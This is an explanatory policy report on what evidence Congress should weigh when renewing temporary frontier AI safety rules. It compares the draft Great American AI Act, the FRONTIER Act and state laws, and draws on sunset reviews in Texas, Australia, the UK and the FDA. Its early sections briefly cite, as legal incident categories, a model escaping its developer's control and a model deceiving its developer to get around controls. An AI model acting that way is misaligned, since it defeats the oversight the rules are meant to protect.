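# What evidence should decide whether temporary frontier AI safety rules are renewed

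## What the temporary rules are and what a renewal vote decides

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a small number of companies train with enormous amounts of computing power. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, recent US laws and bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. They also use revenue or spending thresholds to identify the largest developers, which have heavier duties.

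The rules address catastrophic risk, which lawmakers define roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The definition doesn't cover bias, copyright or lost jobs, which are left to other laws.

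Four duties recur in the bills. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a model report (the bills call it a transparency report) covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. They must tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Some versions also require developers to let outsiders check their work.

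Outside checks come in two kinds. A compliance audit tests whether a developer follows the law and its own framework. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could pass the audit and fail the assessment. The federal proposals would leave adequacy assessments to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the government to do them.

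Most statutes stay in force until lawmakers repeal them. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless lawmakers act. A vote to continue the expiring law, unchanged or amended, is a renewal, which Congress usually calls reauthorization.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The most complete example of temporary frontier rules is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. Three of its sections are relevant here.

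Section 111 sets out the transparency duties. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework. It would then have to review the framework annually and justify any material change within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers with at least $50 million in revenue would have to produce only model reports and incident reports. Incident reports would be due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Section 112 would require large developers to have a licensed verification organization conduct a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, would issue the licences and read the results.

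Section 121 would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, meaning that states could not keep or enforce such a law. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that development means what a developer does before it deploys the model, so states could still regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. But if a state rule on chatbots requires a company to change how it trains the underlying model, it is hard to tell whether the rule regulates development or use.

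Each of the three sections would cease to have effect three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it prior to that date". Section 102, which would give CAISI a basis in statute, also ends after three years, as does the Commerce Secretary's power to write regulations under section 111. If Congress renewed the duties but overlooked section 102, developers would be sending their reports to an office with no basis in statute. The draft's whistleblower protection, in section 113, has no end date.

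The full set of duties would also run for only two of the three years. Suppose the draft had become law on January 1, 2027. Frameworks and first audits would fall due a year later, and everything would expire on January 1, 2030. CAISI's director would owe Congress yearly reports on January 1 of 2028, 2029 and 2030. The first would arrive before most of the duties had taken effect, and the third on the day they expired. Members voting during 2029 would therefore have only one report on a full year of operation, along with perhaps three or four rounds of audits.

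In those reports, the director must give Congress anonymized totals of critical safety incidents, propose updates to the definitions, and list gaps in the office's legal powers. Section 111 does not require an estimate of what the duties cost or what developers would have done without them. A renewal debate would depend on those two points, and the draft does not assign anyone to collect the facts.

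### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The draft remained a draft, but on July 23, 2026 the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. They developed it as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). None of the bill's nine sections contains a sunset for the duties or for preemption, so if it passed as written, Congress would never have to vote on renewing them.

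It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below:

- Every frontier developer publishes model reports and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It also publishes a safety framework, registers with the Commerce Department and undergoes a yearly compliance audit.
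- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also retain a verification organization, which assesses the adequacy of its safeguards at least every six months.

The two texts also define a critical safety incident differently. The draft includes a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if nobody is harmed. The FRONTIER Act drops that item but adds harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Many near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not, would therefore be reported to the government only under the draft, which would affect any later record.

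H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Senate talks on a separate bipartisan bill had stalled by the end of September. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Bills expire at the end of the Congress in which they were introduced, so unless H.R. 9925 passes within weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new leadership.

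States have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are law. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June, and by July the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed it with the other two as a state statute that the bill's preemption clause targets. All three require frameworks, model reports and incident reports much like the federal ones. The differences are in deadlines, penalties and audits, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with those in the June draft.

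| Measure | Stage | Incident reports due | Outside check | Highest fine | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | 15 days | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Three years after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, in committee | 72 hours | Compliance yearly; adequacy at least every six months for the top tier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breach of an emergency order | None |
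| California SB 53 | Enacted | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | None listed |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 72 hours | None | $3 million for repeat violations | None listed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | 72 hours | Yes, by a third party | $3 million for repeat violations | None listed |

Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor DLA Piper mentions an expiry date for any of the three state laws. Some AI statutes do have end dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was originally set to be repealed after about a year, and in 2025 the legislature moved that date to 2027. But the Utah act is mostly about telling consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

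As of December 2026, no temporary frontier safety duties appear to be in force in the United States. The only detailed plan for them is a draft whose sponsors have since put forward a bill without sunsets, and neither has passed. The question of renewal is still worth settling now, because the new Congress will reopen the drafting and an expiry date is easy to add to a bill in a late compromise. If an expiry date does return, evidence for the renewal vote has to be collected from the first day the rules apply.

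### Sunset clauses, review clauses and the four outcomes

People often confuse a sunset clause with a review clause. A review clause requires an official to review a law at intervals, but the law stays in force whatever the official finds. The FRONTIER Act has several such clauses. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years (with power to raise the thresholds but not lower them), and would report incident totals to Congress annually. The Act's duties would continue even if Congress ignored every report, whereas under a sunset clause they would expire unless Congress renewed them. Lawmakers can combine the two by ordering a sunset review, a structured assessment of a law or an agency before its expiry date.

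The June draft sets a date for the renewal decision but no standard for making it. One provision of the FRONTIER Act shows what a standard might look like. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order that lapses after at most 45 days, then with a final order that lapses after 90 days. To renew a final order, the Secretary must make a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Congress needs no such finding to renew a statute, and its vote is valid even if members are reacting to recent headlines or trading votes on another issue.

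Four things can happen when the date arrives.

If the rules lapse, the duties end. This takes no vote, so it can happen by decision or by accident. The draft Great American AI Act would extend another law with an expiry date, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, through fiscal 2035. Objections to a government agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had helped to hold up a long renewal of that law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A safety rule could lapse for similar reasons, without anyone having argued that it failed.

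Congress can extend the rules by keeping the text and setting a later end date. This makes sense when the evidence looks promising but is thin. Congress may also extend the rules to avoid deciding, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason applies.

In an *amendment*, Congress continues the law in a different form, with or without a new end date. It might keep incident reporting and drop the audits, or change the revenue threshold. Amendment needs the most detailed evidence, because judging the law as a whole doesn't show which parts to change.

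*Permanence.* Congress removes the end date. Later lawmakers can still repeal the law, but they will need a majority to do it. Permanence makes sense only if the risk seems likely to last and the duties seem likely to remain sound as the technology changes in ways nobody can yet describe.

Each section of the draft has its own sunset clause, so Congress could choose a different outcome for each. It might make the transparency duties permanent, extend the audits for two years and let preemption expire.

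### When duties and preemption part company

The most important of those mixed outcomes concern the states. Under the draft, the federal duties and the preemption of state law would expire on the same day, but Congress could renew either one without the other.

If Congress renews both, states still cannot regulate model development, and state attorneys general who have opted in continue to receive reports and sue under the federal law.

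If both lapse, the federal duties end and the state laws presumably return, because preemption ordinarily suspends a state statute without repealing it. But the draft forbids states to "continue in effect" the laws it covers, and the operative text of section 121 has no provision for what happens to those laws at expiry. A developer could therefore argue that California and New York must pass their laws again. A state might also have repealed its law in the meantime, or disbanded the staff who enforced it. If the laws do revive, New York and Illinois would again require incident reports within 72 hours, and only Illinois would require an outside audit.

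The benefit of renewal has to be measured against what would replace the federal duties, which may be three state laws that require most of the same things. Renewal might then mainly add the adequacy assessments and coverage of any developer that the three states cannot reach.

If Congress renews the duties and lets preemption lapse, developers must follow both federal and state rules. A company might have 15 days to report an incident to the federal government and three days to report the same incident to New York. Complying with both costs more, but states regain the freedom to try stricter rules, and researchers get different rules to compare.

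In the remaining case, Congress renews preemption but lets the duties lapse. States then could not regulate the development of AI models, and the federal government would no longer do so. General law, lawsuits under the common law, and state rules on how people use AI would all survive. The whistleblower section would also survive, but it would be weaker because it protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and less of that law would remain in force. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. In this case, that ceiling would remain after the federal duties had lapsed. A single sentence in the statute could prevent this by providing that preemption lasts only as long as the duties do, but the draft doesn't include one.

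The FRONTIER Act avoids these timing problems because neither half of it expires. Its preemption would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Only an act of Congress could restore those powers, and states could choose the timing only if they persuaded Congress to take it up. Much of the argument over temporary rules is about who has to persuade Congress to act, which is why the length of a sunset becomes a bargaining chip.

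### Four questions for a renewal

Whatever the mix of outcomes, a member of Congress who wanted to vote on the merits would need answers to four questions.

*Does the risk persist?* Lawmakers pass a temporary rule when they are unsure how a danger will develop, and they should know more by the time it expires. Incident reports, near misses and tests of new models can all help show whether the risk remains, but none is conclusive alone. A year without a known serious incident may mean that models are safe, that the rules are working, or that nobody detected one. The law may also stop covering the right models. A threshold of 10^26 operations may in time include many harmless models, or miss a dangerous one trained more efficiently.

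*Do the duties change what developers do?* Answering this requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the rule. Several large developers published safety frameworks before any law required it, so the existence of a framework in 2029 would prove very little about the effect of a law passed in 2027. Better evidence would be a change that followed from the duty, such as a company delaying a release after an assessment or fixing a weakness that an auditor found.

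The relevant cost is the marginal compliance cost, which is what a developer spends because of the rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. The rule can also burden developers in ways that don't show up as spending. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in June to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and to the risk that data-sharing would expose trade secrets. The draft would also authorize $100 million in public money for CAISI in each of three fiscal years.

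*Would another rule do better?* A duty can pass the first three tests and still be worse than an alternative. The draft would require adequacy assessments twice a year for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in a single year, while the FRONTIER Act requires them only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These designs cannot both be the best, and lawmakers can use a renewal to switch from one to the other.

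The fourth question is easy to skip because renewal debates tend to narrow to whether to keep the law or let it lapse. If the risk has grown and the duties have changed nothing, the evidence favors amending the law more than either of those options. But opponents will say that the law failed and should lapse, and supporters will say that the danger is too great to let any law go.

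## How governments routinely review laws before they expire

Congress could draw on existing review procedures to answer those questions. Texas reviews its state agencies on a schedule, Australia and the United Kingdom review their regulations, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reviewed every five years to keep the fees that fund its work on new drugs. If nobody acts, the Texas agencies, the Australian regulations and the FDA's authority to collect those fees expire. British regulations stay in force whether or not anyone reviews them, which makes the United Kingdom a useful comparison.

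### Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission

Since 1977, Texas law has given many state agencies an end date. Each agency closes on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews these agencies, and 134 bodies are on its current schedule, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025).

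A review starts about two years before the end date, when the agency files a self-evaluation covering its programs, performance data and the problems it sees. The commission's staff then do their own research and invite comments. They keep these comments confidential, even from the agency and the commission's members, so a licensed business can criticize its regulator without being identified. The staff publish a report with recommendations. The agency responds at a public hearing, where anyone may testify, and the commission votes on what to recommend at a second meeting. The legislature then considers a bill containing the recommendations and can rewrite it like any other bill. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind down.

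The Texas Sunset Act lists 16 questions for every review. Several are housekeeping, such as whether the agency follows open-meetings law. Others apply to almost any regulation:

- How far has the agency achieved its objectives?
- Could it be less burdensome and still protect the public?
- How much does it duplicate the work of other agencies?
- Would abolishing it bring in the federal government or cost the state federal money?
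- Do the reports that the law requires from it serve a useful purpose?

For agencies that license occupations, reviewers also ask whether market forces, private certification or the enforcement of other laws could do the same job.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54. Reviews more often lead to changes in the law, and since 2001 the legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations.

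The commission also credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. Those figures imply a budget of about $65 million over forty years, or a little over $100,000 a review, not counting the time agencies spend on their self-evaluations. The savings warrant more caution than the costs because they include forecasts by the commission, which has an interest in showing that its work is worthwhile. For 2025, it reported $135 million in net savings over the next five years, but the result would have been a net cost without one recommendation, that the prison system place inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner, which is expected to save more than $147 million.

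Abolishing an agency can change little if its work moves elsewhere, as happened in Texas in 2025. Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued the commission, so it closed on September 1. But a separate bill moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new end date in 2029.

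The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that favors smaller government, objects that special interests have used the sunset process to expand government. It argues that they attach unrelated proposals to sunset bills because those bills have to pass. The group has its own agenda, but any lobby could use the same tactic, including AI developers and their critics.

### Other states' sunset laws

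Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. About three dozen states had one by the early 1980s, and roughly a dozen of those later repealed or suspended theirs. Supporters had hoped to shrink government, but legislatures closed few important agencies and spent much staff and committee time on the reviews.

It is hard to say whether sunset laws work, because states adopted quite different kinds of review under that name. A history by the Sunset Advisory Commission describes one-time reviews of every agency, staggered reviews over a fixed period, reviews of whole groups of services, and laws that let the reviewing body choose which agencies to examine and when. A comparison of states with and without a sunset law treats all of these as the same. Texas's totals also don't show what its legislature would have done anyway, since states without sunset laws also merge agencies and repeal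 old rules.

The Texas record is most convincing on minor licensing. In the two sessions before 2025, the process led legislators to eliminate 68 types of license, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals, in fields such as cemetery brokerage and guard dog training. Legislators seldom have a reason to spend time on such minor occupations, so the schedule itself plausibly caused the change. The argument is weaker for frontier AI because Congress will be debating it with or without a sunset.

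### Australia's ten-year expiry

Australia sets expiry dates for "legislative instruments", the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under powers granted by an Act. Four states had done this since the 1980s. When the federal parliament followed in 2003, it chose ten years over the states' shorter periods (Argument, *Recent developments in the regime for sunsetting of Commonwealth delegated legislation*).

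An instrument now expires on the first April 1 or October 1 that falls on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) sets out what happens before then. Eighteen months before the expiry date, the Attorney-General gives both houses of parliament a list of the instruments due to expire. The Office sends agencies further lists twelve and six months before the date. Each agency reviews its instruments, remakes those it still needs and repeals the rest.

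If an agency runs out of time, the Attorney-General can defer expiry by up to two years, with published reasons, or align the dates of related instruments so that the agency can review them together. Either house can also vote to keep an instrument for another ten years. But neither a deferral nor an alignment can revive an expired instrument, and the drafting office warns that agencies often underestimate the work.

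The evidence required depends on what the agency wants to do. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Sunsetting legislative instruments* (2023), an agency compares an instrument's performance with having no regulation. Remaking an instrument with more than minor effects normally requires a full impact analysis, but thousands of instruments began to expire in 2015, so the government created a shortcut. An agency that plans no significant changes can consult the people affected, do its own assessment and have a senior official certify in a published letter that the instrument works effectively and efficiently. The agency must do the full analysis if it finds that the instrument works badly or wants to make changes with more than minor effects. Letting an instrument lapse requires no impact analysis, even if the consequences are large.

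This makes it easiest for an agency to find that its rule works and leave it unchanged. A frontier AI law could easily create the same incentive if Congress asked for detailed evidence only when someone proposed an amendment. Extending the law or letting it lapse needs as much justification as amending it, because either can be a serious mistake.

### Britain's post-implementation reviews

Under a 2015 Act, British ministers who make regulations affecting business must either include a review clause or explain why a review would be inappropriate. A department normally completes the first "post-implementation review" within five years and further reviews every five years, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories* (2025). The committee, an independent body, checks the quality of the evidence in the larger reviews.

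The government's *Supplementary Guide* to these reviews, updated in July 2025, gives departments questions much like those in Texas. Has the regulation achieved its original objectives? Has it had unintended effects? Are the objectives still valid, is regulation still the best way to achieve them, and could it cost less? Under the guide, departments should have collected baseline data, set a budget for the review and set up systems to gather further data by the time a measure becomes law. Without the baseline data, a reviewer five years later would have nothing to compare the results with.

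Departments have often failed to do the reviews at all. For the UK Parliament's *What happened next?*, the National Audit Office sampled regulations from 2005 and found that 46% had received no evaluation after four years, while 29% had received a full review. The 2015 Act made reviews a legal duty. Departments completed 72% of required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40% in roughly the two years before September 2021, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021). The committee attributed part of the fall to COVID-19 but called the problem "long term and systemic".

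In April 2025 the committee began naming the departments that were behind, and the publicity helped somewhat. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) counted 85 overdue reviews. The number fell to 47 by December and was still 47 in May, when the committee published *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The committee's chair, Gibson (2026), reported in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* that it had fallen to 40 by November. The environment department has cleared a backlog that once stood at 56. The transport department promised to clear its own by June 2025 but still had six overdue reviews in November 2026. These are counts of late reviews, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier completion rates.

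Australia also requires post-implementation reviews of some regulations, and departments complete close to 100% of them. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) attributes this to the prime minister's office chasing ministers who are late. Australia also requires far fewer reviews, mainly of regulations with substantial economic effects and those introduced without a proper assessment. Both points favor keeping the list of required reviews short and having someone powerful enforce it. Frontier AI rules would easily qualify for such a list.

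A completed review may not lead to any change in the law. In 2021 the Regulatory Policy Committee found that reviews "very rarely" led to changes in the regulations. Its *From review to reform* (2026) described many reviews that had made a well-supported case for amendment but that no one had followed up. The committee now wants every recommendation to have a named official, a timetable and a way to track progress.

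In Texas, by contrast, the legislature adopts most recommendations. The two systems differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Texas legislators must pass a bill to keep an agency, and that the bill already contains the recommendations. British ministers can file a review and do nothing more. This is an argument for giving frontier AI rules an expiry date instead of the review clauses in the FRONTIER Act. The drawbacks are that the rules could lapse by accident and that lobbies would try to add their own provisions to a bill that must pass.

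### The drug user fee cycle

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies fees to help pay for its reviews of new medicines. The authority lasts five years at a time. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, and the current version runs until the end of September 2027.

Each version comes with a letter in which the FDA commits to measurable goals. One long-standing goal is to act on 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting them for review. The agency reports to Congress every year on whether it met its goals. It has also agreed to outside evaluations. After the 2012 renewal, it hired the consulting firm Eastern Research Group to study a new process for reviewing novel drugs, and the firm produced interim and final assessments during the five-year cycle.

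The FDA starts preparing for a renewal about two years before expiry by holding a public meeting. It then negotiates the next goals and fees with industry, and holds separate regular discussions with patient and consumer groups. By law it must publish minutes of every negotiating meeting with industry, summarizing the substantive proposals and significant disagreements. It publishes draft recommendations, takes public comments and sends a final package to Congress by mid-January of the last year, more than eight months before the deadline.

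Published minutes would work well for frontier AI, where a few technically expert companies also know more than the regulator about what is feasible. Without minutes, the public would see only the agreement between the companies and the regulator.

The performance goals are a less suitable model, because most of them measure speed. Meeting the ten-month goal shows that the FDA works quickly, but judging whether the drugs are safe requires other evidence. A frontier AI regulator could report that developers filed 98% of incident reports on time and completed every audit, and Congress would still not know whether the models had become less dangerous.

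The drug program and the June draft also differ in what expires. If Congress failed to renew the user fees, the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers, but companies would still have to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, because that duty is permanent. The June draft would let the safety duties themselves expire. Congress could follow the drug model by making safety frameworks and incident reporting permanent, and putting the frequency of audits, the size thresholds and CAISI's funding on a five-year cycle. An accidental lapse would then do much less damage.

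### Applying the shared criteria to frontier AI

The four systems differ, but they rely on similar questions. For frontier AI, most of the evidence needed to answer them has to come from developers, auditors or CAISI.

| Criterion | Existing version | Question for frontier AI rules | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Texas: is the agency still needed? | Do the covered models still pose a catastrophic risk, and do any dangerous models fall below the threshold? | Incident reports and test results, including for some models under 10^26 operations |
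| Effect | UK: would the objectives have been achieved anyway? | What did developers change because of the duties? | Developers' practices before the law; dated audit findings and fixes |
| Burden | Texas: could the agency be less restrictive and still protect the public? | Would yearly audits protect the public as well as six-monthly ones? | Actual spending, staff time and release delays |
| Overlap | Texas: does the agency duplicate others? | Which state duties would apply if the federal ones lapsed? | A current list of state laws, in force or suspended |
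| Alternatives | Texas licensing: could private certification do the job? | Would insurers, customers or voluntary commitments secure the same safeguards? | Terms of contracts and insurance policies |
| Use of reports | Texas: do required reports serve a purpose? | Has anyone acted on the model reports and incident reports? | A log of CAISI's responses |

Australia's baseline of "no regulation" would suit frontier AI only if federal preemption of state law continued after the federal duties expired. Otherwise, the baseline is whatever state law would apply once those duties ended.

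The timetables would also be hard to apply to frontier AI rules. If the June draft had become law on January 1, 2027, a Texas-style review would start around January 1, 2028, the day the first frameworks and audits were due. Lawmakers would receive an Australian-style notice in July 2028, after at most two rounds of audits. A British-style five-year review would be due in 2032, two years after the rules had ended.

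A review can also start too early. Gibson and Kenche warn that a review after about two years may measure how smoothly officials introduced a rule rather than its effects, which can take longer to appear. They argue that a premature evaluation can be worse than none, since it uses up resources and prevents a better one later. A five-year term would allow two or three full years of operation before a review that takes two years. Australia's ten years would be far too long for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

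Under British guidance, a measure that costs business more than £50 million a year probably needs a substantial review, and a light review is usually enough for one that costs less than £10 million. Frontier AI rules apply to so few companies that they might cost less than £10 million a year. But the guidance also favors stronger evidence when a measure is novel, contentious or based on untested assumptions, or when little data exists, and all four conditions apply to these rules. The harm that could occur is therefore a better guide to the size of the review than the cost of compliance.

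### Where the fit fails

The largest problem is that these reviews mostly deal with routine events. A licensing agency handles thousands of applications and complaints, so a reviewer can see whether backlogs have shrunk. Frontier AI rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, so a reviewer may have no events to count.

A few years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the rules reduce risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 10% without the rules and 5% with them, the chance of three years without one would be about 73% without the rules (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 86% with them. Even though the rules would have halved the yearly risk, three years without a catastrophe would be the most likely result either way. Gibson and Kenche list the neglect of unlikely extreme events among the reasons why governments' impact assessments underestimate the benefits of regulation.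 Reviewers would have to look for earlier signs of risk, such as near misses, weaknesses that auditors found, and safeguards that failed in tests.

The small number of firms also makes reviews harder. Australian agencies learn about a rule's effects largely by consulting the people it affects. For frontier AI, companies can describe their costs in detail, but the public can't identify the disasters a rule prevented. The companies' cost estimates need checking, since firms that oppose a rule may predict high costs and then find cheaper ways to comply. Confidentiality is also harder to protect. Texas can hide one licensee's complaint among hundreds, but a reader may be able to guess which of five AI developers was involved in an "anonymized" incident.

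Texas reviews an organization, and much of the review concerns how well that organization is run. Under frontier AI rules, most of the work would happen inside private companies and the verification organizations they hire. CAISI could answer its mail promptly and hold good public meetings while the audits it oversees miss serious weaknesses. A reviewer would therefore need access to developers' safety records and auditors' working papers as well as CAISI's files. British and Australian departments generally review their own rules. Under that arrangement, CAISI would judge its own work unless Congress gave the job to an independent reviewer.

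Finally, Texas depends on agencies to evaluate themselves thoroughly. They have good reason to, because an agency that isn't renewed is abolished. A developer that dislikes the AI rules would instead benefit if Congress had little evidence, since the rules expire if Congress is too unsure to act. Congress can't count on that developer to volunteer evidence in the final year, so the original law has to require developers to keep and hand over the relevant records.

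## What past renewals of safety and security laws relied on

The reviews described so far mostly concern laws that few people fight over. Renewing frontier AI rules would more likely set off a political fight, as it does for laws on guns, surveillance and voting rights. This section describes seven such fights. The evidence in them ranged from a single counterterrorism statistic to a record of more than 15,000 pages, and it decided the outcome less often than one might hope.

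### The assault weapons ban and an effect too small to measure

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semiautomatic guns with military-style features, which the law called assault weapons. It also banned ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds. Both bans were to last ten years. In the same law, Congress told the Attorney General to study their effect on violent crime, starting a year after enactment, and to report within 30 months.

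Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper of the Urban Institute, a research organization, met the March 1997 deadline for the only evaluation Congress had ordered. They estimated that gun murders in 1995 were about 6.7% below the level they would have expected without the ban. But they had only one full year of data, which was too little to learn much from, and they couldn't rule out chance.

*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a later update funded by the Justice Department, found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by between 17% and 72% in the six cities examined. Most studies had found that assault weapons were used in about 2% of gun crimes before the ban. Even if no offender switched to another gun, a 72% fall from that level removes the weapons from about 1.4% of gun crimes, and a 17% fall removes them from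 about 0.3%. Gun crime was also dropping steeply across the country, so a researcher could hardly detect a change that small.

The ban on large magazines could have done more, since guns with them made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, but exemptions weakened it. Anything made before the law took effect stayed legal, including, by industry estimates, about 25 million large magazines. Importers brought in another 4.7 million old ones between 1995 and 2000. In the four cities with data, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in their use of assault weapons.

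Koper and colleagues therefore told Congress that it was "premature" to judge the ban, because its effects would arrive gradually as the old stock ran down, but that if Congress renewed it, the effects would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". The Washington Times (2004) reported on the study a month before the ban expired, when the government had not yet released it. The article opened with the prediction that renewal would probably achieve little and put the warning about judging too early further down.

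In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill shielding gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby turned against the amended bill, and senators defeated it 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal. Koper's team finished its report in June, after the decisive votes, and the ban expired on September 13.

Even some supporters of gun control did not regret the end of the assault weapons ban. The Violence Policy Center (2004) complained that manufacturers had made slight cosmetic changes to their guns and sold more than a million of them under the ban, so that "mere renewal would have done little". Opponents pointed out that assault weapons had featured in a small fraction of violent crimes both before and after the ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records.

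If a developer has already published a model's weights, people can keep running copies whatever a later frontier AI law requires of new models. The law would also miss close substitutes for the models it covers, such as a model trained with slightly fewer operations than a 10^26 threshold. An evaluation that groups these with newly covered models could find no effect even if the rule works well on the models it covers.

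The timing of these reports is easier to fix. Congress got one report too early to be informative and another too late to be used. Before a law passes, its drafters can ask a statistician what the smallest effect is that the evaluation could detect by the renewal date. If that effect is implausibly large, the evaluators should measure something the rule affects more directly, such as whether developers changed their safeguards.

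### The chemical security program and the missing vote

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied to plants and warehouses holding chemicals that terrorists could steal or release. Facilities the government rated high-risk had to write security plans and admit federal inspectors. Congress created the program in 2006 with a three-year limit and kept extending it, so by 2023 it had run for 17 years on temporary authority.

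Much of the evidence on whether the program worked came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2013 GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 security plans in their queue. They later cleared the backlog. In 2018 GAO criticized the program's performance metric because it didn't capture how much less vulnerable a facility had become once inspectors had verified its security measures.

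Supporters had a more appealing figure: facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the program, according to Homeland Security data in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. This is of some use because it measures something companies did. But it counts a padlock the same as a redesigned storage system, and it includes any measures companies would have installed anyway.

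Industry wanted the program renewed. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, called it vital to national security. Harrell, a former official, said in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* that the industry loved the regulation because the standards never matured, fines were rare and the cost of complying never rose. Similarly, if AI developers support an audit requirement, the reason may be that it is sensible or that they can meet it with little effort.

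The Senate never tested any of this with a vote. The House passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a request to take it up in the Senate on July 26, 2023, and the Senate soon left for its recess. The program expired on July 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). It would almost certainly have survived if senators had voted on the merits.

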